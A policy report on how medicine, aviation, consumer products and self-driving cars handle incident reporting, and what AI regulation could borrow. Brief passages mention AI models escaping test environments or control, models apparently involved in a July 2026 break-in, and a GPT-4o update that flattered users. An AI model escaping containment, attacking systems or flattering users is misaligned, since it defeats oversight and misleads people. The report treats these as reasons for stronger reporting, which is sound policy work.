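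The rise in reports would be alarming if surgeons had used TruDi equally often before and after the change, but the reports do not include the number of operations. They also rarely identify which part of a device failed. Reuters found 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, and at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. To work out what happened in most of the others, an investigator would need the device's own data and the expertise to interpret it. One FDA unit that assesses medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in 2025, according to current and former staff.

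### Errors that no single patient reveals

The FDA's form works best for an event such as a pump running too fast, because the reporter can describe what the device should have done, what it did and who was hurt. A diagnostic AI can be badly wrong without producing such an event.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, although a doctor who saw only one of those patients could not have known.

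Incident reports can also miss bias. A program that screens for skin cancer might rely too heavily on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so give more false alarms for pale patients. Each false alarm looks like an ordinary mistake until someone compares results across skin tones. Accuracy can also decline when a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients, or when a program trained on data from patients in New York is used in California. The software itself hasn't changed, so nobody has a malfunction to report. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may ignore it rather than report it.

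Gailmard and colleagues expect AI incident reports to reveal patterns of degradation as well as sudden failures. Experience with medical devices gives more support to this expectation for sudden failures than for degradation. Finding a gradual decline requires comparing a program's predictions with what later happened to many patients. Babic and colleagues would require manufacturers to report every three months on changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and to check performance across different groups.

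The FDA is working on a way to measure AI devices in use but has not settled on one. It has asked for comments on how to do this and, according to the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety, has hired ECRI to help develop a method. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but gives no timetable. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finishing this guidance is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

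Since 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise planned software changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. It could then, for example, retrain a program on scans from more hospitals and release the new version without another application, as long as the version passed the agreed tests. The procedure relies on choosing the right tests, which OpenAI had not done before it released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

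### What would work for general-purpose AI

Several of the device rules would suit general-purpose AI with little change. A developer that heard about the pharmacy app's dosing error could ask, as a pump manufacturer must, whether the error would be likely to seriously injure someone if it happened again. A law could give the developer a month to report most events and a few days to report urgent ones. The law could also make clear that a report states only a suspicion, so the developer would not have to wait for proof.

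Other rules depend on a device having a defined use. The FDA clears a heart monitor to detect certain rhythms, so failing to detect them is a malfunction. A general-purpose chatbot has no such defined use. A rule based on malfunctions, like approval before release, would therefore suit specialised products such as the pharmacy app better than the models they are built on.

Medicine also has trained people who see the harm. Hospital staff know what a pump should do, and the hospital has a legal duty to report when one kills a patient. Most people who use a chatbot at home are alone and may not realise that its advice was wrong. Even in hospitals, almost none of the problems in the 1986 audit reached the FDA, so a reporting system for AI that relied mainly on the public would probably miss many incidents.

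The lack of a shared record may be the hardest difference to overcome. The Datalink could find the extra seizures because the same organisation had records of both the vaccinations and the seizures. In the pharmacy example, the developer has a log of the advice and the hospital has a record of the overdose, but nobody has both. Linking them would require a way to identify the boy in each, and his parents might not want an AI company to receive his medical records or a hospital to read their conversations. If they agreed, investigators would have better evidence than they usually get about a drug, because they could read exactly what the mother had asked and what the app had told her to give.

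## How aviation learns from near misses and accidents

In medicine, the FDA both approves products and receives the reports on them, while American aviation divides similar work among three agencies. The FAA certifies aircraft, licenses pilots, enforces its safety rules and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of near misses and hazards.

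Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, says the NTSB, which she chairs, is legally required to establish the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident. The board cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, which the FAA may decline.

The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, relying on what it calls the party system. Manufacturers, airlines, unions and the FAA supply experts who help gather the facts, but the board alone decides the cause. This lets investigators use a company's knowledge of its own product without letting the company judge whether that product was to blame.

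### A warning that came too late

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, treats that near miss as the origin of ASRS.

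United's warning never reached TWA's pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared it only within the company. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives a slightly different account, in which the FAA heard of the incident but "didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975 and, according to AOPA, had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports because it could also suspend pilots' licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to take them. NASA's programme, ASRS, began in April 1976 and was soon receiving about 400 reports a month. This is good evidence that people care who reads their reports, though the FAA was also strengthening its promise of immunity at the time.

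### What happens to an ASRS report

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and descends 400 feet too low. Nobody is hurt, but she has broken a rule, and the FAA may see it on radar. She has ten days to send NASA a report, online or by post. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can also file reports.

If the FAA opens a case, it may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, or if the event involved a crime or an accident or showed that she was not competent to fly. She also loses it if the FAA has found another violation by her in the previous five years.

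Two ASRS analysts read the report within five working days. If the chart could mislead other crews, they can alert the office that publishes it without naming the pilot. An analyst may phone her with questions, which would be impossible if she had reported anonymously. The staff then return the strip of the form with her name on it, which she keeps as proof that she filed on time. They combine her account with any others of the same event and destroy the originals. Reports that analysts select for detailed study go into a public database with the names removed.

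By the end of 2023, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports. ASRS has no authority to correct hazards. Many alerts concern small, fixable problems. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could find hard to see in bad weather.

The best-known contribution of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, such as take-off and landing. The programme's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the rule came out of ASRS reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had also blamed a 1974 crash in Charlotte partly on a distracted crew. The ASRS director also said that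 the programme had never exposed a reporter's identity in its first million reports.

Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA alone, and cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the agency's records. The share of device problems that reached the FDA in the 1986 hospital audit was far lower. Reports of bird strikes are probably easy to collect, because the strikes often leave visible damage and nobody expects to lose a licence over one.

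### Do near misses predict disasters?

NASA (2017) presents incidents as precursors of fatal accidents. The idea is much older than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurer, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 similar accidents without injury. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he estimated 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

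Later researchers could not check Heinrich's figures because his records had not survived. A more serious criticism is that minor and major accidents often have different causes, so reducing one kind may do nothing about the other. At BP's Texas City refinery, injury rates had improved before a tower overflowed with fuel in 2005, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken those rates for evidence that its chemical processes were safe.

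There had been warnings at Texas City, though. In the decade before the explosion, the equipment that released the fuel had let out flammable vapour several times without a disaster. Those near misses were evidence of a risk that the injury rate could not show.

In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, damage, and injuries or deaths on British railways. Only three of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions. This supports learning from near misses within one industry, but it does not establish a fixed ratio of near misses to disasters that a regulator could use to predict when the next disaster will happen.

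The lesson for AI is to sort incidents by how they could lead to serious harm. For predicting whether a model will attack a computer network, one report of a model that broke out of a test environment is much more useful than ten thousand reports of chatbots inventing book titles.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, mechanics in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, and their test did not reveal the error, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. On the next flight, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. The crew switched off the motor that the software was using and landed safely. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's written report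 left out a major warning and the procedure they had used to regain control. The following morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, and on 3 December it completed an estimate of the remaining risk, as FlightGlobal reports. According to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), the FAA estimated that, without improvements, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years. The FAA left the MAX in service while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the total deaths to 346.

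A rough calculation suggests why officials were willing to wait despite the alarming estimate. Spread evenly, 15.4 accidents in 45 years is about one every three years for the whole fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying that winter. On those figures, the chance of a crash in the next three months was less than 1%.

The true risk was probably much higher. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 of 100 crews to follow its directive and react correctly within ten seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken longer than that and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing had not told the FAA, so the agency was relying on an assumption about pilots that the manufacturer had reason to doubt.

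The FAA's head later defended the decision by saying the agency had thought its emergency directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America. In February 2019 the FAA's safety chief had told two members of Congress that the first crash was a "one off" and blamed poor flying. Meanwhile, FAA staff were reviewing MCAS and had found Boeing's safety assessment too unclear for an outsider to understand. Managers were still considering that review when the second aircraft crashed, and then dropped it as "overtaken by events", according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

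According to HSToday, an inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident. That process relies heavily on engineers' judgement. An AI regulator could also have to rely on judgement after a first serious incident, when it would have few cases to study and know less than the developer. Deciding in advance what level of risk requires a developer to withdraw a model would help, as would making the developer hand over any test results that bear on the risk estimate.

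### The helicopter route at Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac that crossed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below a landing jet.

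NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) sets out how much evidence of the danger already existed:

| Source | Period | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
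| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

In the most recent ASRS report, from April 2024, a jet on its way to a different runway passed about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned. The pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and the helicopters over the river.

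Passive surveillance had therefore picked up the problem, but radar data showed how common it was. Before the collision, nobody routinely counted the encounters recorded by radar. An FAA computer system flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them looked mainly for rule violations and classed none as a near midair collision.

A different measure, the rate of automated cockpit instructions to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft, was misleadingly low near Reagan, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. The system on the jet does not give these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, because it would produce too many false alarms near the ground, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. An AI developer could be similarly misled by counting the alerts from a filter that does not cover its riskiest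 product.

The Army had no record of its helicopters' close encounters. A helicopter without a collision-avoidance system could set off an alarm in a jet without its own pilots noticing, and the FAA had no established process for telling them afterwards. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that it had been causing alarms. The NTSB wants the FAA to notify everyone involved promptly and to publish a database of close encounters that uses a single definition of the term.

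The airport's controllers had understood the danger for years. After a near miss in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. FAA managers did not adopt the proposal, and group members recalled getting no explanation. The FAA also refused to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots" because it used that term only for places on the ground. Some employees feared retaliation and would speak to investigators only once they had retired or were about to retire.

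After the crash, the FAA immediately restricted the airspace, and within seven weeks it removed that section of the route from its charts. The NTSB listed the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to act on earlier advice among the probable causes. The FAA was reviewing the safety of its own operation, which was part of the problem. NASA could pass on pilots' reports and the NTSB could make recommendations, but neither could close the route.

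The NTSB had also recommended wider use of equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements. By law the Transportation Department must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them. After the collision the board made 50 more recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) warned that a bill in the House would leave many of them unimplemented.

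### Why most railways stayed out

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railways began as a trial in 2007. It is closely modeled on ASRS, and NASA receives the reports. At one count, only 23 of about 800 railways had joined.

A pilot can use ASRS without her airline's permission because the promise of leniency comes from the FAA. The railway scheme also protects workers from discipline by their employers, so each company must sign an agreement with its unions and the regulator. The largest freight railways promised to join after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. Negotiations then stalled over when a company could still punish someone who had reported a mistake. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, began a trial with about 1,000 employees in 2024.

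### Could AI copy ASRS?

AI engineers do not need a licence to work, so a regulator cannot encourage them to report incidents by offering to spare their licences. They are more likely to fear that their employer will dismiss them or sue them for revealing secrets. An AI scheme would therefore need the kind of protection that railways were reluctant to grant. Because a voluntary scheme might attract few developers for this reason, a law could instead bar retaliation against anyone who reports to the designated body.

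Removing a reporter's name from an AI incident report may not hide her identity. Only a few companies build frontier models, and perhaps five people saw a particular test go wrong. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can publish an account of a missed altitude without revealing who was flying. An AI scheme might have to keep some reports private and publish only the general lesson.

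Unions helped make ASRS trustworthy, and their representatives still sit on the committees that review many pilots' and controllers' reports. Few employees of AI developers have a union to negotiate for them, but many people who use AI at work do, and some also hold licences. Nurses, pharmacists and pilots could report an AI system's mistakes through schemes their professions already know, so hospitals and airlines are more promising places to start AI incident reporting than the developers themselves.

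Airlines also have an unusually strong common interest in safety. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline. When a chatbot fails, by contrast, its developer's rivals may gain customers. A large enough AI disaster would hurt all developers, through public anger or new laws, but that prospect gives a company less reason to share its small failures now than airlines have to share theirs.

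### An independent investigator for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. Such a board could help when different companies hold different parts of the evidence. In the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face had records of the attack on its servers, while OpenAI had records of what its models were trying to do. A board with the legal power to demand both sets of records could combine them in one published account.

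Unlike crash investigators, who cannot repeat an accident, a board investigating AI incidents could give a model the same request thousands of times and measure how often it failed. This would work only if the developer had kept the exact version of the model, along with its instructions, tools and logs, so a duty to preserve evidence would have to come first. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature, and much of the expertise is inside the companies that the board would investigate. The board could use that expertise by adopting aviation's party system, in which companies involved in an accident contribute experts to the investigation, although developers would resist showing their models to rivals.

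The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, drew its members from government and industry and published a highly critical report on a breach at Microsoft. It could not compel evidence, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members during an investigation of Chinese attacks on telephone companies. An AI board would need the power to compel evidence and members whom the government could not easily dismiss.

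An AI incident investigator with a small staff would have to choose its cases. It could investigate a few deaths or escapes from control each year and leave routine failures to developers and existing regulators. The Washington collision is a reason to keep the investigator separate from any agency that approves models, since an investigation might find that the agency itself made mistakes.

Aviation partly separates investigation from liability. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would let companies speak more freely about what went wrong, while injured people could still use the logs as evidence.

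ASRS gives immunity to individuals who report honest mistakes, but it excludes accidents. Gailmard and colleagues would also protect companies. A rule closer to aviation's would protect an engineer who reports, before anyone is hurt, that she accidentally switched off a safety filter, but it would not protect her employer if the same mistake killed a customer.

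## Reporting duties for cars and consumer products

A company can sell a toaster, a treadmill or a car in the United States without prior approval from a federal agency, just as most AI developers can release a model. A regulator may therefore first hear about a product through a report of harm.

### The duty to report a hazardous product

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of kinds of household goods. Some must meet safety standards, and makers of children's products must pay an outside laboratory to test them, but the commission approves almost nothing before sale. Instead, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the commission about dangers they discover.

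According to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so it covers hazards as well as incidents.

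This trigger leaves a lot to judgement. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) noted that neither the law nor the commission's regulations set an objective standard for a substantial defect or an unreasonable risk. A company that does not want to report can always decide that it needs to study the problem further, so the commission limits the delay. CPSC explains that a company that is uncertain may investigate, but normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the commission presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. An AI developer with millions of logs to study could put off a conclusion for even longer, so the same presumption would be useful in an AI law.

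Commission staff assess each report, and many need no further action. If the product is dangerous, the company usually agrees to repair it, replace it or refund the price. Companies that start a recall within 20 working days can use a "fast track", in which staff do not formally decide whether the product was defective. This gives companies a reason to report early.

The commission generally has to keep a company's report confidential unless the company consents, the two sides settle, or the commission files a complaint or publishes a safety finding. Consumers can report injuries separately on a public website, where the manufacturer can reply.

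Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, began to hear in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects under the back of the belt, but it did not tell the commission until 2021. By then it had received more than 150 such reports, including reports of a child's death and 13 injuries. In April 2021 the commission published a warning, which Peloton called inaccurate and misleading. Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills the next month.

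In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay $19.1 million, about $16 million for reporting late and the rest for distributing machines after the recall. The $16 million was close to the legal maximum, which is now $17.15 million for a related series of violations. But it came to about $130 for each treadmill, which had sold for more than $4,000. Executives may fear prosecution more than fines. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report a defect in dehumidifiers their company had imported, some of which caught fire. They were the first individuals convicted under this law.

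The European Union makes more of its information public. Since December 2024, a manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous has had to correct or withdraw it immediately and inform national authorities through an online portal. It must also report accidents in which the product killed or seriously harmed someone. When a national authority acts against a dangerous product, it enters an alert in Safety Gate, which all member states share. Anyone can look up the product's name, its photograph and what the authority did. Authorities entered 4,137 alerts in 2024, a record at the time. Because an authority has already acted, an alert comes later than a company's first report to the CPSC, but shoppers and regulators in other countries can use it immediately.

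### Self-certified cars and the TREAD Act

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some models and tests them, investigates complaints and can order recalls, but it does not approve a new model before sale. A car can therefore be on the road before NHTSA determines whether it complies. In September 2026 Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi already running in Austin, because Tesla had not gone through the exemption process that its competitor Zoox had completed.

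Since 1974, manufacturers have had to report safety defects to NHTSA. They have five working days to do so, but that period starts only when the company decides that a defect exists.

In the 1990s, the treads of Firestone tyres peeled off at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, and many of the cars rolled over. A researcher at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 cases in 1998. In 1999 Ford began replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries, and it had no duty to report this in the United States. NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station had broadcast a story about the tyres and more drivers had complained. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August. NHTSA eventually linked them to 271 American deaths.

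Congress passed the TREAD Act within three months of the recall. Under the early warning system it created, manufacturers send NHTSA quarterly data on claims of death and injury, along with counts of property damage claims, complaints, warranty repairs and field reports. They must also report recalls abroad. Congress wanted the agency to be able to see a pattern before the manufacturer admitted to a defect.

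### How a faulty ignition switch stayed hidden

The first big test of early warning reporting went badly. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition switch out of the run position, which shut off the engine and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash.

GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall while moving. They classed this as a customer convenience issue, not a safety issue, so the company did not consider it a defect it had to report. GM avoided calling problems defects in cases beyond this switch too. A 2008 training presentation told staff to avoid certain words in their documents and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

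NHTSA had signs of the problem. In 2007 one of its officials proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A panel turned the proposal down because the Cobalt did not stand out from similar cars. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that manufacturers had wide discretion in assigning incidents to broad categories, such as "airbags" or "electrical system", and that NHTSA did little to check their choices. Reports of a switch fault that kept airbags from inflating could be scattered across several categories. NHTSA staff had also overlooked a state trooper's report in their files that identified the switch as a possible cause.

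In 2013, an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt compared her ignition switch with a newer one and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. GM began its recall in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum at the time, and in 2015 the company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

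Between 2003 and 2014, Honda left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its early warning reports. It blamed data entry and coding mistakes and its own overly narrow reading of what counted as a "written notice" of a claim. NHTSA fined Honda $70 million in 2015, partly because it had also left out warranty claims.

GM's and Honda's failures show a risk for AI laws. If a company has to report only after it reaches a conclusion, such as "this is a safety defect" or "the model caused the harm", it can avoid reporting by never reaching that conclusion.

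### Crash reports for automated driving

The early warning reports were of little use for automated driving. They arrive only quarterly and do not identify which cars have automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. A manufacturer has to include a fatal crash only if somebody has alleged a defect.

In June 2021 NHTSA therefore ordered companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention. NHTSA already had the power to demand information from manufacturers, so it did not need a new law. The order is probably the closest working precedent for compulsory AI incident reporting.

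NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag inflates | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
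| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver shortly before impact.

This design closes the gaps that GM and Honda used. The company must report a crash in which an airbag inflated, whether or not it thinks the software was to blame. "Notice" covers information from any source and in any form, including news stories and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified it. The company can ask NHTSA to keep only three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. A company that fails to report truthfully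 and on time can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What NHTSA changed in 2025

The original order gave companies one day to report a crash that killed someone, put someone in hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and required them to report every automated driving crash, however small. In April 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline to five days, stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. Its chief counsel said the changes would help manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

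The one-day rule, which Gailmard and colleagues had cited as a good example of rapid reporting, required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes. A very short deadline is worth the burden on companies only if someone at the regulator is ready to act on the report.

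After considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided in May 2026 to leave the order unchanged. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called compulsory reporting "essential" to the agency's work. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, according to the agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

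The order names 106 companies. NHTSA expects them to file about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours, and estimates the total labour cost at $2.4 million. That is about $250 per filing, a small sum for a company testing robotaxis.

### What the crash reports show and what they led to

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes in which its system was engaged. In 97% of the 446 rear-end collisions among cars and other light vehicles, another vehicle hit the automated one. The software could still be at fault in some of these collisions, because a car that stops for no good reason can cause someone to run into it. NHTSA saved work by dropping reports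 of many of the minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, but it may have lost some evidence of this fault.

The reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while for other cars the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner calls. A company that monitors its cars well can therefore appear to have more crashes than one that does not. In an earlier summary, NHTSA warned that the total number of reports was "not a meaningful safety metric".

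Companies also do not have to report how far their cars have driven. Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), but nobody can tell from that number alone whether the cars are safe. When the count was four, TechSpot calculated a rate of about one crash per 62,500 miles, but only because Tesla had told investors its mileage. TechSpot also cited an analysis that found Tesla blacked out much more of its reports than its competitor Waymo.

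Some commenters asked NHTSA to require mileage figures. It refused, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce scorecards, and that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects but less helpful to a city deciding whether to welcome a robotaxi company, because crash counts without mileage don't give a crash rate.

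The order has had some success as an early warning. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility with the "Full Self-Driving" system on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports were enough because they described similar circumstances. In May 2025, after another NHTSA investigation, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis because they could run into gates and chains.

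The largest recall connected with these systems came in December 2023, when Tesla updated the software in about two million cars to make Autopilot check drivers' attention more often. The order was only partly responsible for the recall, since NHTSA was already collecting cases of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles before the order was issued. In April 2024, after more crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix was good enough. An AI regulator would also need to check whether fixes work, because a developer can send out a software update in hours without showing that it solves the problem.

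The order does not require companies to report dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They hit nobody, so Waymo did not have to report this. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing a news report, the Austin school district supplied more cases, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Companies also do not have to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Two months earlier, NHTSA had rejected a suggestion to make companies report near misses, because of the extra work.

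### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the deadline, but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day update. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging by the morning after the crash. In meetings with regulators, staff had tried to show the dragging by playing the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

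California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the first part of the video. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full recording and received it ten days after the first meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in the state. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars.

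In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the false reports. In November it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The fines were very small compared with that investment, and the suspension did far more damage. California could impose the suspension because, unlike the federal government, it requires a permit for driverless cars. The strongest sanction for a misleading report therefore came from an approval system.

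### Reporting without approval

Outsiders helped to expose the problems at Firestone, GM and Cruise, as journalists did with Philips's breathing machines. Outsiders could investigate the car cases because a crash leaves a wreck, a police report and often witnesses. Many AI failures leave no comparable evidence outside the developer's logs, so an AI regulator would depend more on access to those logs and on employees who report problems. Consumer product law already protects such employees.

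Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages candour. Unlike NASA's aviation scheme, the crash order mainly serves to hold companies responsible, so it depends on clear triggers and a regulator that checks compliance. It can work without approval before sale, provided the regulator can also get a dangerous product off the road.

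Crash reports may also lead to more assessment before release. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is responding to driverless cars' mishaps by developing requirements for how the cars behave. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate plan to seek comments on repeatable tests of their driving. After five years of crash reports, whoever writes those tests will have a much better idea of what to include than anyone had in 2021.

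## Which AI events should be reported, by whom and to whom

NHTSA could base its crash order on a short list of results because anyone can recognise a death, an inflated airbag or a towed car. AI systems cause more varied harm that is often harder to see, so the designer of an AI reporting system has more to decide. Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare) and sorted these decisions into seven categories.

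| Decision | Options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn from failures, or hold companies responsible for them | People who fear punishment say less |
| Who reports, and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Each group sees only part of what happened |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Details of a security incident can help the next attacker |
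| Stage | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Earlier stages give more warning but many more reports |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or required by law | Voluntary reports are patchy, and compulsory ones may contain the bare minimum |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Nobody can put questions to an anonymous reporter |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action | All of these need expert staff |

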